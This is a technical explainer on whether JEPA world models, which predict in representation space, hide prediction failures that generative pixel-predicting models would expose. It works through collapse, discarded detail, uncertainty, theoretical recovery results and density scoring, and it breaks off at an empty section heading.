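# Whether predicting in abstract representation space hides what a world model cannot predict

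## What the two kinds of model predict and how each can be wrong

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, often given an action. Engineers build world models so that a robot or software agent can try out actions in the model before taking them. For example, a robot's world model receives the current camera frame and a proposed push, and predicts the result. A planning program then picks the push with the best predicted result. The raw data the model receives, such as a camera frame, is called an observation.

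Two designs compete. Generative models learn to predict or reconstruct the observations themselves. Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, work at one remove. A neural network, the encoder, turns each observation into a representation (a list of numbers, which the literature also calls a latent or an embedding), and a second network, the predictor, forecasts the next representation from the current one. No part of a JEPA has to produce a picture. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, proposed the design in 2022, and his company AMI Labs has since raised more than $1 billion, according to Brown University (2026). In robotics, generative video models still dominated in early 2026, by the account of a Princeton roboticist, animajumdar (2026), in *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*

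A JEPA drops detail that it cannot predict, and in its standard form it assigns no probability to anything the camera records. That could make its forecasts cleaner. It could also make its mistakes harder to find, because its predictions are lists of numbers, which people can't compare with the real frame by eye as they can a predicted frame.

### One scene, two forecasts

A fixed camera films a table from above. A ball rolls towards a post in the middle of the table, a robot arm can nudge the ball, and a curtain behind the table moves in a draught. The current frame is x, the arm's nudge is a, and the frame a moment later is x′.

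A generative model takes x and a and outputs a probability distribution over next frames, q(x′ | x, a). When the camera delivers the real x′, the training program reads off how much probability the model had given to that frame. This number is the likelihood (a probability density, for continuous data such as pixel brightness), and training pushes down its negative logarithm:

loss = −log q(x′ | x, a)

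The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the actual outcome a probability of one half and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred, so the loss is much larger when the model is confidently wrong than when it hedges.

The target x′ comes from the camera, so nothing the model learns can change it. Someone who distrusts the developer can film the table, ask for the forecasts and score them against the recording. Not every generative model computes an exact likelihood, but each outputs something that a person can compare with the recording. The drawback is that the model has to account for everything in view. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and in this scene most of the ones that are hard to forecast come from the curtain.

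A JEPA handles the same moment differently. The encoder f turns x into f(x). The predictor p takes f(x) and a and outputs p(f(x), a), the forecast of the next representation. Once x′ arrives, the encoder turns that frame into f(x′), and training pushes down the squared distance between the two:

loss = ‖p(f(x), a) − f(x′)‖² + λ · (penalty against collapse)

The distance in the first term is the representation error, and λ sets the weight of the second.

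The penalty is there because the encoder can minimize the first term by giving every frame the same representation. The predictor then only has to repeat that representation, so the error falls to zero even though the model has learned nothing about balls. Researchers call this collapse. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes complete collapse, where all inputs land on nearly the same point, from dimensional collapse, where they fill only a few of the available dimensions. It also notes that learning by reconstruction guards against collapse, since a network cannot rebuild a frame from a representation that has lost the frame's content.

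A JEPA needs an added safeguard to stop its encoder from giving every input the same representation. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) uses a penalty that Balestriero and LeCun devised. It projects a batch of representations onto 1,024 random directions, compares the distribution along each direction with a bell curve, and penalizes any mismatch. A constant encoder incurs a large penalty because all its outputs fall at a single point along every direction. The penalty forces representations to vary, but it does not specify which features of the scene they must encode, so the variation could come from the ball's position or the colour of the table.

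The encoder therefore produces the target that the forecast is scored against in training. Cheung and He (2026) point out in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* that the resulting score has no interpretable units and cannot be compared across models, because each model has its own scale. An encoder that shrank all its outputs tenfold would cut the squared error a hundredfold without improving the forecast of the ball. A penalty like LeWorldModel's prevents this by fixing the spread of the outputs, but a representation error of 0.8 still does not correspond to a known number of centimetres on the table.

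The JEPA loss has a limited probabilistic interpretation. Huang (2026), in *MDN-VJEPA*, observes that squared error equals, up to constants, the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian whose width is fixed in advance. Under this interpretation, the JEPA does predict a distribution, but over representations and with the same uncertainty in every situation. A separate claim, which *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) reports from earlier work, is that the penalty against collapse also leaves a usable density of the inputs inside the encoder.

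### The case for dropping detail, and the worry

LeCun's argument starts with the example of a camera pointing at the corner of a room. It appears in Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026), a Chinese edition of his keynote at the computer-vision conference ECCV. The next frame depends on whether somebody outside the shot walks in and whether the light changes, and the current frame shows neither. A text model can handle this kind of uncertainty because its vocabulary is finite, so it can give every possible next word a probability. LeCun says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that nobody knows how to build a probability distribution over all possible video frames.

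The ideal gas law predicts pressure without tracking the position and velocity of any molecule. Similarly, LeCun (2022) writes in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* that the JEPA's main advantage is predicting in representation space, where it doesn't have to predict every detail because the encoder can eliminate the irrelevant ones. Litman (2026) explains in *The Annotated JEPA* why training steers the encoder away from random texture. If the target representation contained such texture, no amount of context would help the predictor.

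By April 2026, the advice was firmer. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) told other scientists to abandon generative models and to replace probabilistic models with energy-based ones. An energy-based model scores how well a possible future fits the past, with lower scores for better fits. Unlike probabilities, these scores need not add up to one. In a JEPA, the score, or energy, is the representation error.

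The strongest form of this argument also favours the JEPA for detecting errors. Most of a generative model's loss on the table scene comes from the curtain, which makes a surprise in the ball's path harder to detect. If a JEPA's representation leaves out the curtain, its remaining error comes from the ball.

The worry is that predictability and importance are different properties. animajumdar expects JEPAs to become a critical part of robotics within about five years, but treats this as the main open technical question about them, because a feature that maps every image to a constant is perfectly predictable and useless to a robot. Suppose the ball has a hairline crack on its underside. The earlier frames can't be used to predict when the crack will roll into view, so training encourages the encoder to leave it out. Once cracked and intact balls have the same representation, they also have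 the same representation error, and nothing computed from the representation can measure uncertainty about the crack. LeCun's position paper calls this property encoder invariance: outcomes that the encoder maps to one value get identical energies. He counts it as a strength because it lets the model cover many possible futures at once, but it is a strength only when the differences between those futures don't matter, as with the folds of a curtain.

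If balls in the training recordings often broke on the post, information about cracks would improve the predictions, and training would push the encoder to keep it. The encoder is more likely to drop details whose consequences are rare, delayed or absent in the training data. A generative model can also neglect a crack, since twenty pixels out of 50,176 barely affect its loss. But its loss does include those pixels, and its forecast has to show something there.

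*Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), which LeCun wrote with Anna Dawid, acknowledges two drawbacks of giving up probabilities. Uncertainty becomes hard to understand, and energies have arbitrary units, so they cannot be compared between models.

### Four kinds of failure

*Discarded detail* is the failure in which the encoder leaves out something that matters, like the crack. The representation error may still be tiny, because the predictor may correctly predict everything the encoder kept.

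*Averaged outcomes* is the failure in which the model merges several possible futures into one prediction. Suppose the ball hits the post head-on and is equally likely to go left (−1) or right (+1). The single prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 0, which is where the post stands. Huang gives the same example with a robot that may pass an obstacle on either side, and warns that a rare but important branch can vanish. If the ball drops off the table in 5 runs out of 100, and a drop counts as 1 and no drop as 0, the best single forecast is 0.05, which a planner can hardly distinguish from safety.

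Generative models that output one prediction under squared error also average possible outcomes. Their averages look blurry, which LeCun uses in his lecture as evidence against predicting pixels. A person can see that a blurred ball is wrong, but can't see the same error in an average of two representations, because it is a list of numbers. LeCun wants models to cover several futures. He lists this as a requirement in his September 2025 slides (LeCun, 2025), and the 2022 design includes an extra input for it, a latent variable that could be 0 if a car at a fork turns left and 1 if it turns right. Many working JEPAs leave that input out, and *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) describes JEPA world models as deterministic by design. Some variants are probabilistic, including *VJEPA* (2026), which forecasts a distribution over representations.

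*Wrong prediction* means that the predicted representation differs from the one that actually follows. For example, the encoder keeps a ball's position, but the predictor puts the ball ten centimetres too far along. Representation error measures this directly, though in units that are hard to interpret. Cheung and He show how to separate wrong prediction from discarded detail in a simulator, where the true positions are known. They train a small network, a decoder, to read positions from the encoder's representations of real frames, then apply it to the predictor's output. The predictor is responsible only for error beyond what the decoder already makes on real frames. In generative video, wrong predictions are often easy to see, and animajumdar lists objects that duplicate, morph or appear from nowhere.

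*Unfamiliar input* means using the model on data unlike its training data, such as when a glass ball replaces the rubber one. Researchers call such data out of distribution. Problems also arise in situations that are merely rare in the training data. On a simulated block-pushing task, Cheung and He sorted the starting positions by how often the training data had contained the block nearby. Before any further training, LeWorldModel reached the goal from all of the common positions and 80% of the rare ones, and its one-step predictions of the block's position were worse where data were sparse.

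The two failures can occur together when the encoder discards the detail that makes an input unfamiliar. For example, an encoder that never needed to separate glass from rubber may give an unfamiliar glass ball the representation of a rubber one. The model then processes the scene as an ordinary one.

### Detecting, auditing and reporting

Whether an error is hidden depends on who is looking for it and when. Detecting an error means flagging, during operation or soon after, that a forecast has failed. For a JEPA, the obvious signal is the representation error, but it can be computed only after x′ arrives. A planner that predicts ten steps ahead can't yet compute this error for the tenth step, because there is no tenth frame to encode.

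In an audit, an outsider checks a model's forecasts without having to trust the developer. A generative model's forecasts can be compared directly with footage. Checking a JEPA's forecasts also requires its encoder, so the audit relies on part of the system being audited. Training a separate decoder to turn representations back into pictures helps, but the decoder has to fill in every pixel, including those the representation holds no information about. A plausible picture of an intact ball is therefore no evidence that the representation records whether the ball is cracked.

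In the third case, the model outputs a numerical estimate of its own uncertainty with the forecast, before the outcome is known. A distribution over frames includes such an estimate, though it may be a poor one, but a single predicted representation does not.

### Three systems, and how a planner uses a forecast

LeWorldModel, a small JEPA by Maes and colleagues, has about 15 million parameters and represents each frame with 192 numbers. It learns its encoder and predictor together from raw video and recorded actions, and training takes a few hours on one GPU.

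*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a frozen encoder from DINOv2, a large pretrained image model. Training changes only the predictor, so the representation cannot collapse. An optional decoder turns the predictions into images that people can inspect.

The Dreamer family of agents, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, also predicts forward in a compact latent state. This report groups Dreamer with the generative models because it trains that state to reconstruct images and predict reward. It uses the predicted sequences to learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions.

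LeWorldModel and DINO-WM choose actions by search. The user supplies a picture of the goal, such as the ball resting in a corner, and the encoder turns it into a goal representation. The planner draws many candidate action sequences at random and runs each one through the predictor, feeding each output back in as the next input. This chain of predictions is called a rollout. The planner scores each sequence by the squared distance between the last predicted representation and the goal representation. It keeps the sequences with the smallest distances, draws new candidates near them and repeats. In LeWorldModel, the robot then carries out only the first few actions before it observes again and replans, because errors accumulate along a rollout.

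This procedure makes all four failures more serious. Whatever the encoder discards cannot affect a plan's score, so a plan that cracks the ball can score the same as one that doesn't. *CriticJEPA* (2026) notes that optimising actions against a learned model can favour unfamiliar inputs on which the model's forecasts are too optimistic. A predictor that is right on average may therefore still be wrong about the plan that the search selects.

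### Uncertainty and how to measure it

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world. After hitting the post head-on, the ball may go left or right, and more training will not let the model predict which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, as with the glass ball, and more data would reduce it. The survey *World Models* (2026) holds that a model needs stochastic representations, which can stand for more than one outcome, to capture aleatoric uncertainty. A planner should allow for both directions when the ball may hit the post, but it should slow down or hand over to a person when it encounters the glass ball.

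Researchers often measure epistemic uncertainty by ensemble disagreement, the spread among the predictions of several separately trained predictors. The predictors tend to agree where training data were plentiful and diverge where data were missing, because each extrapolates differently. But if they share an encoder, they all lack whatever information it discards. If the encoder omits a crack in a ball, for example, the predictors can agree perfectly about the ball even though none of them has information about the crack.

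A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among the cases where it gives the ball a 70% chance of passing left, the ball should pass left about 70% of the time. A JEPA that outputs a single representation gives no probabilities, so it can't be calibrated until someone adds a method for deriving them from its output.

The usual measure of an alarm's performance is AUROC, the chance that the alarm scores a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect alarm gives 1. AUROC doesn't account for how rare failures are, which matters in practice. An alarm that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes has an AUROC of roughly 0.9 or better, but if one run in a thousand fails, only about one in 110 of the runs it flags will be a failure.

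## What theory says disappears from the score when the model learns its own target

Unlike a generative model's loss, which covers everything the camera records, a JEPA's loss covers only what its encoder keeps. Cases small enough to calculate by hand show what that loss can leave out.

### A warning lamp

Suppose a warning lamp on the wall behind the table lights at random in 1% of frames, regardless of what happened before. Nothing else in the scene changes, so both kinds of model can predict the rest perfectly.

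A correct generative model gives the lamp a 1% chance of lighting in the next frame. Its loss is easiest to read in bits, using the negative logarithm to base 2, so that each halving of the probability adds one bit. A dark frame costs 0.0145 bits and a lit frame costs 6.6, which gives an average of

0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 = 0.08 bits per frame

No other forecast has a lower average. A model that gave the lamp a one-in-a-million chance of coming on would average 0.2 bits, with a spike of 19.9 bits whenever it did. A generative model therefore scores worse if it hasn't learned how often the lamp comes on.

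In a JEPA, ignoring a lamp that lights unpredictably can improve the score. If the encoder ignores the lamp, lit and dark frames have the same representation, the predictor outputs that representation, and the error is zero in every frame. Suppose instead that the encoder uses one of its numbers to record the lamp. The penalty against collapse holds that number to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so if the lamp is lit in 1% of frames, the number is about −0.1 in dark frames and 9.95 in lit ones. Because the predictor's input doesn't indicate which is coming, its best forecast is 0, and its squared error averages 1. A number that recorded the colour of a tablecloth, which changes only between recordings, could have the same variance and add no error. When the representation has room for only one of these numbers, training favours the one that records the tablecloth's colour.

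The encoder that keeps the lamp would make lit frames easy to detect, with an error of 99 in those frames and 0.01 in dark ones, but training discourages that encoder. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) reports the same effect in small trained networks, where a random bit could be recovered from the JEPA representations no more accurately than by guessing.

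However, training does not remove everything unpredictable. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) argues that a JEPA selects features as a set. Among the sets that fill the representation's capacity, an ideally trained encoder keeps the one whose current values carry the most information about its own next values. Equivalently, it minimizes the sum of two quantities. The first is the uncertainty about the set's next values that would remain even if the predictor saw the whole current frame. The second, which the paper calls predictive leakage, is the information about those next values that the current frame contains and the set lacks.

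A random lamp always adds to the uncertainty. But if a robot arm stops one frame after the lamp lights, an encoder that keeps the arm and drops the lamp can't forecast the stop, which adds leakage. Keeping the lamp removes that leakage, which may outweigh the added uncertainty. This helps only if the consequence appears within the prediction step. If the model predicts one frame ahead, keeping a lamp that warns of a breakdown an hour later doesn't reduce leakage in this way.

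The proof assumes that every encoder's outputs exactly follow the same Gaussian distribution and that prediction errors are Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. Without the second assumption, training still maximizes a lower bound on the information that one representation carries about the next.

### Finding the lamp among 10,000 pixels

The lamp calculation favours the generative model because nothing else moves. Suppose the curtain is also blowing, and the frame has 10,000 pixels whose surprise varies independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. The frame's total surprise then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √10,000 = 50 bits. The lamp's 6.6-bit spike is about an eighth of that, too small to notice in the total.

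Scoring each region separately makes the spike visible. In a patch of 16 pixels around the lamp, the noise has a standard deviation of only 2 bits, so the spike is 3.3 standard deviations above the average. This works well for someone who already knows where to look. For someone who doesn't, the lamp is still hard to find, even though the likelihood includes it. The lamp lights in one frame in a hundred, but scanning all 625 patches with an alarm threshold of 3.3 standard deviations gives a false alarm in roughly one frame in four, if the noise is Gaussian.

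Comparing two generative models is easier. Suppose one assigns the lamp its correct 1% chance, the other assigns it one in a million, and their predictions are otherwise identical. Subtracting their scores frame by frame cancels the curtain's contribution exactly and leaves a difference of 13.3 bits in every lit frame. The difference is meaningful because both models assign probabilities to the same pixels.

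### A ball with two possible destinations

For the ball that goes to −1 or +1 with equal chance, a forecast of m has an expected squared error of

½(m − 1)² + ½(m + 1)² = m² + 1

The minimum is at m = 0, where the ball never goes. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Huang, 2026) gives the general rule that, under squared error, the best single prediction is the average of the possible targets.

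An output of 0 would also be correct for a ball that always stops at the post, and a predictor that had learned only the ball's average position would give the same output. These cases can't be told apart from the output before the ball arrives. Afterwards, the error is 1 whichever way the ball went, which shows that the forecast was poor but not that there were two possible outcomes. A ball whose position followed a bell curve with variance 1 would produce the same average error. A generative model that puts half its probability on each side has a loss of one bit every time, but its forecast includes both outcomes before the ball arrives.

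A JEPA can also reduce its error by changing the target. Suppose the encoder stops recording the ball's position and records only its distance from the post. Both outcomes now have the value 1, the predictor forecasts 1, and the error falls from 1 to 0. The penalty against collapse doesn't prevent this, since the distance still varies as the ball rolls. The model no longer averages two outcomes, but it has discarded which side the ball ended up on. A generative model can't reduce its error this way because its target is the real frame, which always shows the ball on one side.

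*A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) replaces the single prediction with a distribution over representations, as other papers do.

### Errors without a common scale

Dividing every representation by 10 divides the squared error by 100 without giving the model any more information about the ball. *Social-JEPA* (2026) gives the general form of this argument for a JEPA with no penalty on the distribution of its representations. If an encoder f and predictor p have zero error, then so do A·f(x) and A·p(A⁻¹z), where z is a representation and A is any invertible linear transformation. When the error is low but not zero, moderate transformations barely change the loss.

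Such a transformation can stretch one feature more than another, which can change which frame looks most surprising. Suppose one frame has an error of 0.4 in the ball's position and 0.1 in the light level, and another has errors of 0.1 and 0.5. Their squared errors are 0.17 and 0.26, so the second frame looks more surprising. If the encoder doubles the scale of the ball's position, the squared errors become 0.65 and 0.29, and the first frame looks more surprising.

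A penalty like LeWorldModel's removes most of this freedom. It holds the variance at 1 in every direction, so the only transformations left are rotations and reflections, which don't change distances. A predictor that always guesses the average then has an error of 1 per dimension, which gives other errors a reference point. Errors from different encoders still aren't comparable. An encoder that records the tablecloth will have a lower error than one that records the ball, because the tablecloth is easier to predict.

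Likelihoods of continuous data also depend on units. Multiplying all brightness values by ten raises the loss by 3.3 bits per pixel for every model, so the differences between models stay the same.

The training loss can fail to reveal collapse. According to *UWM-JEPA* (2026), collapsed and healthy encoders can produce nearly identical loss curves because the penalty terms settle near a fixed value in both cases. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) describes a run in which the training loss fell while the representations of held-out data collapsed to an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions in use) of 1.57. The loss on held-out data had spiked, so monitoring it would have given a warning.

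### What a representation can answer

As with the lamp and the ball, we can use representations to answer a question, and to check the answer, only to the extent that the answer depends on information the encoder kept.

If two frames have the same representation, but the lamp is lit in one and dark in the other, any calculation that starts from the representation returns the same result for both, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. This applies to a better predictor, a larger ensemble and a planner's score. It follows from the data-processing inequality in information theory, which states that no processing of a signal can add information about its source.

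An encoder may keep only part of the information needed to answer a question. If it records the ball's position to the nearest 10 centimetres, we can usually tell which half of the table the ball is on, but not whether it stopped 2 centimetres from the edge. An encoder may also drop a feature but keep another that reveals it. If the arm stops after every lamp signal and at no other time, the arm's state reveals the signal one frame late.

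Accuracy can be high even when a representation lacks a rare feature. The lamp is off in 99% of frames, so a program that always answers "off" is right in 99% of them, even if the representation it reads contains no information about the lamp.

In practice, a neural network rarely gives two different images exactly the same numbers, and a trace of the lamp might remain in the sixth decimal place. Levy and colleagues therefore count a feature as represented only if a function can recover its value from the representation and small changes to the representation change the function's output only slightly. Such a trace fails this test, although a sensitive enough probe might still find it.

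The rule limits only what people can learn from representations, so an operator who stores the camera frames can still run a separate lamp detector on them.

### When a JEPA recovers the whole state

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gives the most favourable theoretical result for JEPAs. It proves that in a certain class of worlds, the best encoder keeps everything.

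In their setting, N hidden numbers, z, describe the state of the world, such as the positions of objects and the brightness of the light. The camera turns z into a frame. From one frame to the next, the state changes according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive values. Training pulls the representations of successive frames together while holding their overall distribution to a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. This version of the design, LeJEPA, has no predictor. The lowest possible loss is 2(1 − ρ)N, and an encoder reaches it only if its representation is a rotation or reflection of z.

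Distorted copies of a variable are harder to predict than the variable itself. A number that depends linearly on one hidden variable has a correlation of ρ between frames, while the purely quadratic part of a distortion has a correlation of ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, the losses are 0.20, 0.38 and 0.54 respectively, so any nonlinear distortion of the state raises the loss. The encoder must also fill N independent dimensions, and the world has only N variables, so the best encoder can't leave one out.

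In such a world, the scale problem disappears too. Rotations preserve distances, so the distance between two representations equals the distance between the true states, measured in standard deviations. Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner using the representation finds the same plan as one with access to the true state, as long as rotating the state doesn't change the planner's costs.

These guarantees depend on strong assumptions:

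- The hidden variables are independent and Gaussian, and their overall distribution doesn't change over time.
- Each variable changes through added noise, and all of them share one value of ρ.
- The encoder outputs exactly as many numbers as the world has variables.
- Training reaches the exact optimum.

The lamp violates the first two. Its state is either on or off, so it is not Gaussian, and it is uncorrelated from one frame to the next, while the rest of the room changes slowly.

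The assumption that all variables share the same ρ matters. Suppose a world has a slow variable with ρ = 0.99 and a faster one with ρ = 0.9, and the penalty requires only that the encoder's two numbers be uncorrelated and have variance 1. Recording both variables gives a loss of 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22. Recording the slow variable and a rescaled copy of its square gives 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06, so the encoder achieves a lower loss by dropping the fast variable. The full Gaussian penalty rules out this pair because the two numbers aren't independent, but real training satisfies that penalty only approximately.

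Klindt and colleagues tested the assumptions on a simulated two-joint arm. When they drew the joint angles from the process in the theorem, the encoder recovered them with an R² of up to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When they used the movements of a trained control policy, which break several assumptions, overall R² never exceeded 0.5. With frames one step apart, a linear readout recovered one joint fairly well (0.71) and the other not at all.

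They also prove that recovery degrades gradually when training falls short of the optimum. But a loss only slightly above the minimum can hide the failure to recover a whole variable. With 192 hidden variables, to match the size of LeWorldModel's representation, and ρ = 0.9, the minimum loss is 38.4. An encoder that recovers 191 variables and outputs the square of one of them in place of the last has a loss of 38.58, less than half a percent higher. Their bound, which also uses only averages, variances and correlations, allows for this case. A developer would have to know ρ, a property of the hidden state, to notice the gap.

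The theorem doesn't cover the predictor that action-conditioned models like LeWorldModel use. The paper reports that adding a predictor made almost no difference to recovery in tests with eight variables, but acknowledges that a flexible predictor could compensate for a distorted representation.

### Mixed variables and curved spaces

Even perfect recovery up to a rotation leaves the variables mixed together. After a 45-degree rotation, one number might be the ball's position plus the light level, and another the difference between them, so neither gives the ball's position alone. *DSReg* (2026) argues that no requirement on the distribution of representations can separate the variables. A person with labelled examples can find the direction that corresponds to the ball, but has to know in advance to look for it.

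Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) prove in *I Act Therefore I Am* that a modified JEPA can recover each variable separately if different actions change the world in sufficiently different ways. For d variables, their condition requires 2d + 1 suitable actions, or 21 for a world with ten variables. They also add a term that rewards the encoder for preserving information, and they assume that each frame determines the full state. The encoder can still stretch each variable unevenly, so distances again lose their meaning. The theorem of Klindt and colleagues preserves distances but leaves the variables mixed.

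Some variables don't fit a Gaussian. A joint angle, for example, returns to its starting point after a full turn, so its values form a circle. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) extends the recovery theorem to spheres and some other curved spaces, and shows that training towards a target distribution of the wrong shape distorts the representation. A developer therefore has to know something about the shape of the hidden state before choosing the penalty. The paper also assumes that observations lose no information about the state. A crack on the underside of the ball, out of the camera's view, violates that assumption for every kind of model.

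### What a low loss guarantees for planning

A planner can succeed without the full state. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* derives how much a low training error limits poor planning.

For each action, the possible transitions can be laid out in a table with a row for every possible current frame and a column for every possible next frame. Each cell gives the frequency of that pair, adjusted for how common the two frames are. The table is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. The paper proves that training its version of a JEPA amounts to approximating this table with k patterns, where k is the number of values in the representation. The lowest possible approximation error is the sum of the squared strengths of the patterns left out. If the strengths are 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, that error is 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26 for a representation with two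 values and 0.01 for one with three.

The random lamp adds only patterns of strength zero because the current frame contains no information about its next state. In this theory, a representation of any size can therefore omit the lamp without worsening the score. If the lamp instead signals that the arm will stop in the next frame, it contributes to a pattern with positive strength, and omitting that pattern worsens the score.

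The paper measures a plan's regret, which is how much less likely it is to reach the goal frame than the best possible plan. For a plan of T steps,

regret ≤ 2 · T · c · √(approximation error)

where c depends on how common the goal frame is compared with the starting frame. With c = 1 and an approximation error of 0.01, the regret of a one-step plan is at most 0.2. For ten steps the limit is 2, which guarantees nothing, since a difference between probabilities can't exceed 1. Bringing the ten-step limit down to 0.2 would require an error of 0.0001. The guarantee is also weaker for rare starting points. If the start is a hundred times rarer than the goal, c can reach 10.

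The approximation error differs from the number a developer sees during training by a constant that depends on the table, and nobody has that table for real video. The theory also requires representations of fixed length and a penalty against collapse that differs from LeWorldModel's. For plans of more than one step, it assumes that each frame and action lead to exactly one next frame, which excludes the ball that may go either way. Regret counts only whether the robot reaches the goal frame, so if the lamp means "stop the robot", a plan that ignores it can have zero regret.

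The same analysis supports predicting in representation space. A larger representation leaves out fewer patterns but needs more data to learn them reliably. At the extreme, predicting the raw input leaves nothing out but has the largest error from limited data. In the paper's simulation of a moving point, both approaches did about equally well on short tasks, but raw-input prediction fell well behind when the observations were noisy and the task needed about 25 planning decisions.

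### What the proofs leave open

Theory can show that an encoder may drop the lamp without raising its error, but not whether a particular trained encoder has done so. When Klindt and colleagues gave the encoder fewer outputs than the world had variables, it kept some combinations of variables intact and lost the rest. They write that the question of which ones it keeps "remains open". They also concede that nobody can determine from observations alone whether the hidden variables are Gaussian.

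Theory also doesn't favour one design in every setting. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that reconstruction is preferable when noise is low and joint embedding when it is high. Measurements are needed to tell which case applies to a particular robot's camera. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) concludes from a toy linear system that it is premature to dismiss reconstruction, and adds that researchers rarely know the true hidden variables in realistic settings. Without knowing those variables, researchers can't directly check whether a model has recovered them.

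The mathematics also has no term for importance unless someone adds one, such as a reward. A decorative lamp that blinks at random and a fire alarm that went off only in random tests can produce identical training footage. Training a JEPA on that footage favors dropping the alarm as much as the lamp.

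## Whether a trained joint-embedding model contains a probability for its inputs

A standard JEPA doesn't output a probability for a camera frame, but its encoder may contain one. Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Embeddings*, argue that the safeguard against collapse forces the encoder to learn how common different inputs are. They extract this information with a formula called JEPA-SCORE. If the formula works, an operator can measure how unusual the current frame is without retraining the JEPA.

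### Density from slopes

Suppose an encoder outputs one number for the ball's position on a one-metre track, and training requires these outputs to spread evenly between 0 and 1. In 90% of the training frames the ball is on the left half, and within each half all positions are equally common. The encoder then has to map the left half to nine tenths of the output range and the right half to the remaining tenth, so moving the ball by 1 centimetre changes the output by 0.018 on the left and by 0.002 on the right.

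These slopes, 1.8 and 0.2 per metre, equal the density of training frames on each side, since 90% of the frames spread over half a metre gives 1.8 per metre. Someone with the encoder but not the training data can therefore find out how common any position was in training by measuring the slope there.

In practice, penalties push representations toward a Gaussian instead of an even spread. In many dimensions the difference is small, because nearly all points drawn from a Gaussian lie at about the same distance from the centre, spread evenly over a thin shell. In LeWorldModel, which uses 192 dimensions, that distance varies by only about 5%. JEPA-SCORE ignores this variation and uses only the slopes. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, measured the effect of a similar omission in Glow, a generative model whose exact likelihood contains both terms. Ranking images by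 the slope term alone gave almost the same order as the full likelihood, with a rank correlation of 0.9975.

An encoder for images has many inputs and outputs, so its slopes form a table, the Jacobian. Each cell gives the change in one output number when one pixel value changes slightly. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and a representation of 192 numbers, the table has about 29 million cells. Its singular values summarize it. If we make all possible tiny changes of one fixed size to an image, the resulting representations fill an ellipsoid, and the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are the factors by which the encoder has stretched or shrunk the change along each axis. Their product is the change in volume, which replaces the single slope of the track example. JEPA-SCORE is the logarithm of that product:

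score(x) = log σ₁ + log σ₂ + … + log σᵣ

where r is the number of singular values above zero. Stretch factors of 4 and 0.5, for example, multiply to 2 and give a score of 0.69. A higher score means a more common input.

### Tests on synthetic data and photographs

Balestriero and colleagues first tested the Gaussian requirement without a prediction task, using artificial data with known density, drawn from Gaussian mixtures in 64 to 512 dimensions. The correlation between the score and the true log density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94 and usually rose with more data. In 128 dimensions, it rose from 0.75 with 512 samples to 0.94 with 4,096. A correlation of 0.64 means that the score accounts for about 41% of the variation in log density.

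Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so the tests on large pretrained models are less strict. Balestriero and colleagues scored images with DINOv2, with I-JEPA (a JEPA for still images) and with MetaCLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Galaxy images scored much lower than photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. Within classes of birds, flying birds scored high and sitting ones low. Different models ranked the same photographs as the most and least likely of about 1,000.

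Galaxies differ from ImageNet photographs in so many ways that even a poor density estimate could separate them. The models may also agree with one another because they all favour simple pictures. Lu and colleagues applied the same kind of score to I-JEPA and compared its ranking of small photographs with how well each photograph compresses as a JPEG file. The rank correlation was 0.58, with simpler images scoring higher. Generative models showed the same preference, at 0.73 to 0.90. DINOv2 was an exception, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the enlargement needed to fit its input size. On larger ImageNet photographs, I-JEPA, DINOv2 and a generative diffusion model all had correlations between 0.51 and 0.66.

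To test whether simple images score higher because they are more common, Lu and colleagues retrained three generative models on only the 10% of images that had scored lowest, which were the most complex. The new rankings still correlated with the old ones at 0.80 to 1.00, although the training data no longer included the simple images that ranked highest. A density score can therefore reflect a bias of neural networks more than the contents of the training data. The researchers did not repeat this experiment with JEPAs, but because the problem has been measured in generative models, those models have no advantage over JEPAs in this respect. On the table, an unfamiliar glass ball in front of a plain wall might score higher than a familiar rubber ball in front of a folded curtain.

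But simplicity can't be the whole explanation. Handwritten digits are among the simplest images in common use, yet Balestriero and colleagues found that both digits and galaxies scored lower in models pretrained on more data than the smallest I-JEPA. Even perfect density estimation doesn't guarantee good anomaly detection, according to *Machine Learning* (2025).

### Rare cells and rare images

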